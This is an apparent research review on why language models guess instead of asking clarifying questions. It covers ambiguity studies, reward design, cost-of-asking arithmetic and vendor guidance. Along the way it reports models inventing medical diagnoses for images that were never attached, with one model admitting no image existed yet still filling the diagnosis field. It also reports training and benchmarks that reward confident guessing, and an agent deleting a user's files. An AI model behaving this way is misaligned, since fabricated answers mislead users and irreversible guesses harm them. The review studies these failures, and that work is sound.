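| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

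GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than the other models, but it still did so less than 2% of the time when a question lacked only its scope. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more coverage than reports that didn't mention a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because agents mainly mention large gaps, where a guess is more likely to be wrong whether or not the agent admits to guessing.

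### Ten programs with the same mistake

If a model assigned substantial probability to several readings of a prompt, running the prompt repeatedly would produce different answers, and software could treat the disagreement as a sign that the prompt is ambiguous. Some coding tools do this by generating several programs from one description, running them on the same inputs, and asking the user a question only if the programs behave differently.

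Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether a model's programs behave differently from one another when the task description is flawed. They used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for each task. In 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs gave the same results on every test input.

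The programs often agreed on the wrong reading. In 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten behaved alike and were wrong, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. Some of the original tasks also have gaps. One asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's author wanted the largest whole number. Most programmers would probably have made the same guess as Claude.

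These models seem to stick to one reading more consistently than they would if they chose each reading in proportion to how many users want it. If a model chose between two readings in the 70-to-30 proportion of the dinner example, ten programs would all follow the same reading only about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured how real users would divide over the MBPP tasks, but it suggests that models settle on the most probable intent, as Liu and colleagues claim.

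Sampling more programs helps, but slowly. With 25 programs per task, all the programs still agreed on between 24% and 62% of the altered tasks. Richter and Papadakis calculate that being reasonably confident of having missed less than 1% of a model's alternatives would take 300 programs per task, which would cost over $391 for the whole benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Disagreement is a useful sign of an incomplete description because it rises on average when something is missing, but agreement is only weak evidence that the description is complete.

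Extra information in the prompt works better. Descriptions in another benchmark, HumanEval, include examples of inputs and correct outputs, which make up for some of the missing detail. When these descriptions became underspecified, Claude's single-attempt success rate fell by only 5 percentage points, compared with 36 points on the ambiguous MBPP tasks.

### Diagnoses without an image

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested an extreme case of missing information by asking Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a mole without attaching an image. Most of the prompts gave the patient's age, sex and race, as in "I am a 65-year-old white man." Vohra sent 11,700 requests in total. The models declined about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, *CMU Study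 Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

The diagnoses that the models invented depended on how the prompt described the patient. Claude never diagnosed the mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but it diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 94% of replies to the 65-year-old white man. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of replies to 32-year-old Black men and women who asked about an X-ray. One of Claude's replies listed sarcoidosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". Gemini almost always declined to give a diagnosis.

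The prompt made declining harder than usual by falsely stating that one image was attached and by requiring the models to fill in a form with a diagnosis field, though they could leave that field empty. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined every request from the 65-year-old white man, while GPT-5.4 behaved much as before in the case Vohra repeated with it. In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still entered a diagnosis in the form.

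Melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans, so Vohra can't tell whether the models had absorbed a prejudice or a correct belief about who gets which disease. But correct beliefs alone would not produce these answers. Fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma, according to a cancer centre that Sapio cites. The best guess about an unseen mole is therefore that it is harmless, even on a man of 65 and even though people photograph the moles that worry them. The models apparently named the disease most closely associated with the patient's group rather than the one a member of that group is most likely to have. Medical writing covers melanoma much more than harmless moles, and a prior learned from text may reflect that.

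Liu and colleagues assume that a model's prior matches what people in general want, and that models have similar priors because they train on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for the second assumption. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. But models' guesses about missing information can differ widely. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the earlier study from which Vohra took the method, three models described a picture of a planet or moon that nobody had attached. One identified it as Saturn, another as Mars and the third as the Moon. Defaults also change between versions of one model. Yang and colleagues found that an update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it, although users' wishes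 can hardly have changed that much in three months.

### How far people are from the average

If everyone wanted roughly the same thing, a good guess at the average would be enough. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users type a prompt and choose the better of two replies from unnamed models. From these votes, they estimated how much users value accuracy, length, tables and other features, and how widely these tastes vary.

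The average user slightly prefers a reply with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without. Emoji are similarly divisive, with 46% of users against them. Users agree more about length, and only 9% prefer shorter replies. The average preference is therefore a fairly safe guess for length, but little better than chance for tables and emoji.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' replies for each request, and compared it with always using the model with the highest average rating. Choosing based on the prompt alone would beat that model 54% of the time, and also using the user's tastes would raise this to 65%. Adding those tastes to the top-rated model's instructions worked about as well, winning 68% of the time on a smaller set of prompts. These are predictions about simulated users. Since the method treats every vote as if it came from a different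 person, it may also count one person's changing moods as differences between people. The study covers tastes in style, not facts about a user's situation, such as a dinner guest who can't eat fish.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences also pushes models towards a compromise that may satisfy neither side. If half of all users want a dinner for £20 a head and half want one for £100, a £60 menu matches the average but suits nobody. Settling on the most common intent is a different failure, because it at least suits the users who have that intent.

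### Learning from a user's past

The average-user view suggests a remedy, which is to give the model information about the individual user. Shopping sites already do this. *IntentTune* (2026), which describes a system for online shops, gives the example of a customer who searches for "boots" after looking at girls' footwear and probably means girls' boots. In the formula, the customer's history changes P(I | C) while the search stays the same.

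Liu and colleagues built a remedy of this kind for conversations. They pair a conversation in which the model failed with a successful attempt at the same task, in which a single message gave the complete request. A language model compares the two and writes a few rules for turning the conversation into the single message. Another model, the mediator, uses these rules to rewrite everything said so far in a new conversation as one complete request. The assistant then answers only that request.

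On the piecemeal benchmark, this step raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.6 to 73.9, GPT-5.2's from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8 to 81.9. These gains recovered between 55% and 62% of what each model had lost. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5.

The gain is substantial, but it has little to do with knowing the user. Liu and colleagues describe the past conversations as a record of a person's habits of expression, but those in the experiment came from a simulated user on five benchmark tasks of each type. The sample rules they print would suit anybody. For example, the mediator should collect the numbers and relationships that the user has provided, ignore the assistant's replies, and delete phrases such as "by the way". Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the conversation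 usually already contained the facts the assistant needed. The mediator helped by gathering scattered information, and the experiment does not show whether a real person's history would reveal private details that the conversation lacks.

Tests with individual histories have had mixed results. *APeB* (2026) asked models to use a vague request to identify which product a shopper had bought. A shopper's own history helped more than a shuffled or altered one, so it contained useful clues. However, general-purpose language models gained little from longer histories, while a system trained for the task improved substantially. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on a phone. With more of the user's history, the agents inferred preferences better and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they did not get better at recognising which details the history had left open.

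## The view that training rewards answering over asking

When a private detail is in neither the prompt nor the user's history, a model can still ask for it, but chatbots rarely do. One explanation is that post-training has taught them not to ask, even though they are able to. A clarifying question helps only after the user has answered it, and replies are usually scored before then.

### How a single reply earns its score

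In the preference stage of post-training, a rater reads a conversation that ends with a user's message and ranks several candidates for the next reply. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these rankings to score new replies one at a time. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of ranked replies.

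With either method, raters rank or score the model's question before anyone has answered it. A rater might compare a full dinner menu with "How many guests are coming?" without seeing the menu the model would write once it had the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers". Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, add that the rater is not the user. A rater with no dinner to plan may not be able to tell whether the model guessed the number of guests correctly. The paper also cites evidence that raters like long replies more than users do, which puts a one-line question at a disadvantage.

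Herlihy and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between two goals. If θ is what the user wants, q the prompt, a the reply and U its usefulness, single-reply training looks for the replies that maximise

E[U(θ, q, a)]

where E means the average over users and replies. A user would be better served by replies that maximise

E[U(θ, q, a, o, a′, …)]

where o is the user's response and a′ is the model's next reply. The first expression has no o in it, so a reply earns nothing for the information it would have brought in.

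### A worked example

Suppose a model's guess at a missing detail is right 60% of the time. A right guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A clarifying question graded on its own scores 0.3 because it is relevant. If the conversation continues, the question leads to the right answer, which scores 0.9 because the extra turn loses 0.1.

| Reply | Scored as a single reply | Scored over the whole conversation |
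|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The guess scores 0.3 higher than the question when only the single reply is scored, and 0.3 lower when the whole conversation is scored. With these numbers, the two methods rank the guess and the question in opposite orders whenever the guess is right between 30% and 90% of the time.

Training turns these differences in score into differences in how often the model asks. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average. Suppose a group contains seven guesses, averaging 0.6, and one question. Under single-reply scoring, the question scores 0.3 and the group averages 0.5625, so the question becomes less likely. Under whole-conversation scoring, the question scores 0.9 and the group averages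 0.6375, so it becomes more likely. If all eight replies are guesses, the model learns nothing about asking under either method, so a reward can't easily bring back a behaviour that has become rare.

The example makes single-reply scoring look better than it is, because it assumes that the rater can recognise a wrong guess. A rater who doesn't know what the user wanted may give full marks to any plausible menu, in which case guessing scores close to 1.

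*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a simulated user wanted a Python function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code straight away, but the code also put everything into lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply asked which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model rated the first reply as more helpful. An automatic test gave both replies zero, since the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained no code. Wu and colleagues then simulated the next few turns of each conversation and scored the outcomes, and the reply that asked questions scored much higher.

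### Evidence from ordinary training

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), a study of grounding, the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other. The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then counted clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I understand". GPT-3.5 produced on average 77.5% fewer of these than people had. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human supporters' turns were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of GPT-3.5's.

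To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten saved versions from each stage of training. They measured whether the model clarified, followed up or acknowledged at the same points as the human supporters. Training on example replies made no clear difference to this agreement. Training on preferences steadily reduced it, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three kinds of act. This is likely because 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, but agreement also fell in models that other researchers had trained on human feedback.

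Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 prompts from a public collection of chats. It labelled more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer depended on important facts the user hadn't given. GPT-4 usually answered even these prompts directly.

They then simulated users who wanted a film and had up to four requirements, only some of which they revealed at first. They scored each recommendation by how many requirements it met. A clarifying question initially scored zero because it recommended no film. But once the user had answered, GPT-4's recommendations were much better than those it made without asking, especially when the first prompt had revealed at most one requirement. Questions were the shortest replies, and direct answers to the vaguest prompts were the longest.

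When Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important factors that the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer, it asked mostly about the vaguest prompts and answered the complete ones. GPT-4 therefore already had the ability to ask and needed only an instruction to use it, at least in this narrow setting with simulated users who patiently answered everything. The link to single-reply scoring is still a conjecture, because Herlihy and colleagues did not retrain the model.

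### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so Kalai and colleagues describe models as always in "test-taking" mode. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

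*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks with this all-or-nothing marking, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. A program that checks for a correct answer will also give a clarifying question zero. However, the argument only partly applies to clarifying questions, because Kalai and colleagues are concerned with facts that the model doesn't know. Asking the user rarely helps with those, but it is often the only way to find out what the user meant.

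Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) note in *A²Search* that standard benchmarks usually accept only one answer, even when a question is ambiguous and several answers are valid. A model that correctly answers a different reading of the question is marked wrong, so training on these scores teaches it to adopt the annotator's reading. *A²Search* instead proposes a reward that gives credit for several valid answers.

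Single-reply scoring doesn't by itself explain why models so rarely state their assumptions. A menu that begins "Assuming six adults" is a complete answer, so a rater has little reason to mark it down. A preference for confidence may be the reason. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this bias. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to prompts that didn't make clear who or what they referred to. Only 27 of the answers (5.7%) first stated an assumption or noted the missing context, although 52% of all the answers were wrong. The study counted those 27 by matching set phrases, so it may have missed some.

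OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also says that reasoning models may learn to be "overly confident about an uncertain answer" because this earns a high reward in training. To test for this, OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while GPT‑5 did so 9% of the time.

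Both are language models, so a fall that large shows that text prediction doesn't inevitably make a model answer as if nothing were missing. It doesn't show that the reward caused the fall, because OpenAI doesn't describe what it changed and the two models differ in many other ways. A missing image is also an unusually obvious gap, and the right response is to point it out. A later model, GPT-5.4, still invented some diagnoses in Vohra's tests with missing images.

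### Scoring the rest of the conversation

If single-reply scoring is to blame, scoring what happens next should produce more and better questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the questions from *AmbigQA*. For each question they simulated several users, each of whom had a different answer in mind. The model proposed a clarifying question, every simulated user replied to it, and the model then answered each of them. The score was the share of users who got the answer they expected:

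score = (number of users who get their answer) ÷ (number of users)

If four users each have a different answer in mind, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores at most 0.25, while a good question can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question must score higher to justify the extra turn.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models in this way. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same candidate questions, scored instead by a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million single-reply preferences. The table gives F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

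| Model | Always answers at once | Asks, trained on single-reply scores | Asks, trained on simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The last two columns differ only in how Zhang and colleagues scored the questions, so comparing them gives unusually direct evidence about the reward. But the models in both columns always asked, so the comparison shows that conversation scores select more useful questions, not that they make a model more willing to ask. Asking also raised scores on unambiguous questions, where there should have been nothing to clarify. One possible reason is that the simulated users knew the expected answer and revealed clues, although Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer itself.

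In another version, the model could either ask or answer. After training on examples, Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time, Llama 3 40% and Gemma 43%. Training on conversation scores raised these shares to 56%, 57% and 61%, and F1 rose for all three models.

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to longer tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They estimated the value of each reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation from it. The reward was the sum of success at the task and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. They used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13%, and accuracy in mathematics rose from 11% to 16.5%, though both scores remained low.

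The results with real people are more persuasive. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, or the newly trained model. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and finished 10.4% faster. They also finished 15.6% faster than users of the model instructed to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions. Questions can evidently save time overall, even though each one adds a turn. Participants also had complaints about the trained model, including one person whom it had asked to repeat information.

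### Putting a price on bad questions

The 0.1 deduction in the worked example matters more than it may seem. Without a cost for asking, a model can learn to hand its work back to the user. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built such a cost into the training of a software and research agent. They had a language model rewrite precise tasks as vague ones and gave the agent a simulated user who knew the precise version. The reward had three parts:

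R = task success + quality of questions + respect for the user's preferences

The agent gained 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions from the precise version of the task. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do research, such as reading the code. The preferences included how many questions a user would tolerate, and when.

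With training, the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100% for finding the faulty part of a program and from 51% to 85% for research. The share stayed low on precise tasks. Letting the untrained agent ask questions had not improved its work.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version on task success alone. It found the faulty code about as well as the version trained on the full reward, scoring 56.8 against 56.3, but only 42% of its sessions counted as low-effort for the user, compared with 76%. When they removed just the part of the reward for good questions, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer. Rewarding task success can therefore teach an agent that asking helps, but not how to limit the effort its questions require from the user.

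Sun and colleagues then had 33 programmers work with the agents on 300 tasks. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, while the untrained version and GPT-5 did so in about 35%. Participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of the trained agent's sessions, and gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. But the trained agent solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained version and 85% for GPT-5. Some participants also complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that repeated itself without making progress when they didn't have the details it asked for.

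### Whether the habit starts in pretraining

Reward training can discourage a model from asking questions only if the model would otherwise ask them. A pretrained model may already favour answering, because pretraining text includes many exam papers, encyclopedias and FAQ pages, whose writers could not ask the reader anything.

Kalai and colleagues partly support this objection. They prove that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in that text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof is about facts, but it shows that confident guesses can begin before any rater has read a reply. They blame later training and testing only for letting these guesses persist.

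Data from Shaikh and colleagues support the same conclusion. Clarifications made up 3.1% of the human supporters' turns, but only 0.5% of Mistral's after training on example replies and before preference training. After preference training, the figure was 0.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral already clarified so rarely that preference training had little to suppress. The example replies may have contributed to the low rate, since fewer than 12% of the samples contained a question from the assistant.

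The explanation therefore better accounts for why models keep answering instead of asking than for how that tendency began. A model may leave pretraining already tending to answer, and single-reply scoring then does nothing to change that. Users see the same behavior either way, but the origin affects how developers can fix it. If preference training had suppressed an existing habit of asking, removing the penalty might be enough to bring it back. If the model never had that habit, developers have to supply examples of good questions first, as Zhang and colleagues did before they changed the reward.

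### Whether the trained models recognise the gap

A model that asks more questions after training may have learned to notice when information is missing, or it may simply ask more often about everything. The trained models do some of both. Wu and colleagues tested theirs on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts that it hadn't trained on. Training raised the share of ambiguous questions that the model met with a question of its own from 16% to 53%. It also raised the share of clear questions that prompted a needless question from 10% to 28%. In percentage points, the increase was about twice as large for ambiguous questions as for clear ones.

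The agent trained by Sun and colleagues was far better at telling vague tasks from precise ones. But a language model made all the vague tasks by removing specifics, so they probably resembled each other in length and style. An agent could learn to ask whenever a request is short and general, without working out what information is missing. A long, detailed request that lacks one crucial fact would be a harder test.

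*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to work out which object a speaker means. Without special training, the model asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and in only 26% of the ambiguous ones. It was no more accurate than a model that never asked, and it was penalized for asking. After training, one version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones. A model that asks at the wrong times can therefore learn when to ask, at least in one narrow task.

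Zhang and colleagues got a weaker result with a wider range of questions. When their Llama 2 model could choose whether to ask, its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time. Asking equally often but at random would have matched 52.1% of the time. The model did better at choosing to answer directly when its answer would be right, so it may have learned to judge its own chances of success more than to notice when a question has two readings.

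A reward can also encourage questions that only look good. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, trained models to ask about pictures. In one example, the model can't tell from the season whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year unless it knows where the photographer was. A question earned 0.5 points for ending in a question mark and staying under 50 words, up to 0.3 for using suitable words, such as "country" when the missing information was cultural, and another 0.3 for not repeating the user's wording. It gained 0.5 if the user's reply changed the final answer or lost 0.3 if it didn't, and it could gain up to 1 point for similarity to a question that a person had approved. A well-formed question that resolved nothing could still earn 0.6 points or more.

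The models did improve. On ClearVQA, a set of picture questions that Cao and colleagues had not used for training, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 8% correctly when it relied on prompting alone, 21% when it always asked and 35% when a separate part of the system decided whether to ask. But that part decided correctly only 53% of the time on this set, down from 70% on questions like those it had trained on. Cao and colleagues take that part's results as a sign that it had learned general patterns for when to ask. Its accuracy was close to a coin toss, though, so the gain probably came more from better questions than from better decisions about when to ask.

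The trained model still sometimes asked about the wrong detail. One user was driving in the left lane and asked whether this was allowed. The answer depends on the country, but the model asked whether the road was one-way or two-way. When the user said it was two-way, the model answered that driving in the left lane was not allowed.

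## The view that making assumptions is usually the right policy

People who think a model should usually make assumptions argue that every clarifying question takes some of the user's time and may not prevent a wrong answer. Many of these questions would also go to users whom a guess would have served just as well. On this view, filling gaps is part of being useful. Someone who asks a colleague to book a meeting room, for example, doesn't want questions about the chairs. A model is at fault only if it guesses badly given the information available, or doesn't disclose a guess that the user needed to see.

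If making assumptions is usually the right policy, a model that rarely asks questions doesn't necessarily have a problem. Whether it does depends on how often it guesses wrong and how much harm the wrong guesses do.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, C the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and q the cost to the user of a question. On average, guessing costs p × C and asking costs q, so the model should ask when

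p × C > q

Suppose a model's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a question would take the user one minute to read and answer. If the model guesses wrong about the tone of a birthday toast, the user might spend two minutes typing a correction and reading the new version. If it guesses wrong about which database a program should use, the user might lose an hour of work.

| | Wrong guess costs 2 minutes | Wrong guess costs 60 minutes |
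|---|---|---|
| Average cost of guessing | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes | 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Better policy | Assume | Ask |
| Chance of error at which the two are equal | 50% | 1.7% |

The model is equally unsure in both cases, yet it should assume in one and ask in the other.

The simple rule assumes that the user's answer removes all chance of error. If a chance of error p′ remains, the question saves only (p − p′) × C, which is zero if the question was about the wrong detail. Suppose the chance of error is 30%, a wrong guess wastes four minutes, and a question takes one minute. Guessing then loses 1.2 minutes on average, so a question that removes all chance of error is just worth asking. If the answer only lowers the chance of error to 10%, the question saves 0.8 minutes and the model should guess.

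How much a question delays the work also depends on when the agent asks it. Someone who gives an agent a long job and goes to lunch may return to find that it stopped after two minutes to ask something. The agent then sat idle for most of an hour, when the user could have answered the same question in a minute before leaving.

The two-minute figure depends on the model using the correction well. If it sticks to its first guess, the mistake takes longer to fix. The losses that Laban and Hayashi measured in piecemeal conversations are a reason to doubt that corrections always work.

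### Actions that are hard to undo

The loss from a wrong guess is usually limited, because at worst the user throws the result away and starts again. The loss from an irreversible action has no such limit. If an agent deletes files that would take 50 hours to recreate, C is 3,000 minutes, and a one-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 3,000. An agent guessing what a stranger wants will almost always have a higher chance of error than that.

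Instead of asking, an agent can also lower C by making its action easy to undo. If it moves the files to a new folder, the user can put them back in two minutes, so the agent should go ahead even with a 30% chance of error.

### The model's estimate of its own error

The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is about right. Such estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the guesses that the model rates as 30% likely to be wrong are wrong.

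Suppose the true chance of error is 30% but the model puts it at 1%. In the two-minute case it guesses, which is the right choice. In the one-hour case it calculates that guessing will waste 0.6 minutes on average, so it guesses again. Guessing actually wastes 18 minutes on average, 17 more than asking would have taken. If the model instead puts the chance of error at 60%, it asks in both cases. This is right in the one-hour case and wastes an average of only 0.4 minutes in the two-minute case. Developers therefore have good reason to make a model lean towards asking when mistakes would be serious.

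The worse a mistake would be, the more precisely the model has to estimate its risk. For the hour's work, it has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and checking whether it can takes hundreds of similar cases. Software can't simply infer p from how consistent the model's answers are, because consistent answers can all be wrong. Richter and Papadakis found that ten programs for a flawed task often agreed with each other and were all incorrect.

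### OpenAI's guidance

A well-known example of a harmful guess comes from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as misunderstanding the task, as distinct from making an error in carrying it out, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. To avoid such misunderstandings, OpenAI wants the model to work out "which actions are sensitive to assumptions" about the user's goals, and to ask questions when appropriate.

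This test is useful because a model can apply it without knowing what the user wants. The model compares how its planned action would turn out under each reading of the request and checks whether some results would be much worse than others. Sorting the files into folders turns out tolerably on almost any reading, while deleting them is right on only one. OpenAI also wants extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

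OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should act only within an agreed scope that covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also keep irreversible actions to a minimum, disclose them and prefer reversible ones. Agreeing on the scope at the start can replace many later questions. But OpenAI also accepts implicit agreement, so the agent may still have to guess what the user has agreed to.

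For ordinary conversation, an earlier version of the Spec had a rule headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule is a guideline, the lowest level of authority OpenAI gives an instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so a model could ask fewer questions when a user is plainly in a hurry, even if the user hasn't requested this.

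OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the company reorganised the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and rewrote the part on side effects. All these versions describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI calls the Spec partly "a target" and says its models do not yet follow it perfectly.

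### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic gives Claude instructions of this kind in a system prompt, a text that the company's apps place before every conversation. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026 and published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic writes that when minor details are missing, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Anthropic tells Claude to ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, for instance when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.

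Vohra's test created that situation, and Claude Opus 4.7 often diagnosed melanoma from a picture that nobody had attached. But the system prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps, and Vohra presumably sent the requests through the API.

Anthropic also wants Claude to look for the missing detail before it asks. Claude can search the web, look up the user's location or check a calendar, which lowers p without taking up the user's time. This works for details someone has recorded. A calendar may show the date of the birthday dinner, but probably not which guest dislikes fish.

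Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a newer model, has no such section in its November 9, 2026 version. It keeps a shorter instruction that Anthropic had already given to Claude Opus 4.5: Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and should ask no more than one question per reply. If a request has several gaps, the best question is about the gap where p × C is largest, which may not be the most obvious one.

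The newer prompt also has exceptions, mostly for cases where a wrong assumption could do more harm. If a user asks about a dose of over-the-counter medicine for a child without giving the child's age or weight, Claude should ask for both, since a small error can seriously harm an infant. For content directed at minors, Anthropic forbids Claude to add assumptions that make a request seem safer than it was as written. If someone wants help deciding how to vote but hasn't mentioned any priorities, Claude should give a short neutral overview, so they have something to read straight away, and then ask what matters most to them.

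The exception for medicine applies only when the user explicitly says that the medicine is for a child, so it doesn't cover a parent who types "how much ibuprofen for a fever?" without mentioning the child. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to assume that the user is a capable adult unless it suspects otherwise. A developer can write a rule that a model should ask when a known kind of detail is missing, but the model can follow the rule only if it recognises the situation.

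Anthropic's constitution advises reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A model can fill too few gaps by reading too literally, or fill gaps the user meant to leave alone by reading too liberally.

If Claude rarely asks questions in the app, part of the reason may be that Anthropic has told it in these instructions to answer first, whatever its training rewarded. The published text isn't enough to tell how much the instructions contribute. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic adds unpublished instructions to the chat prompt and doesn't publish the prompts for its agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

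### How often a deployed agent asks

However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median turn (a stretch of work that ends when Claude Code finishes, asks something or is interrupted) lasts about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Both cases in the table are therefore realistic. A bad guess at the start of a typical turn wastes very little time, but one at the start of the longest turns could waste most of an hour.

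Claude Code's behaviour changes in the direction the rule would recommend. It stops to ask for clarification over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and these requests outnumber users' interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. However, complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that stopped to ask at random points would also ask more often on them, even if it had no sense of what it didn't know.

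Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stopped. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to get approval before an action. These percentages cover only the times Claude Code stopped, so they don't show how many vague requests it handled by guessing.

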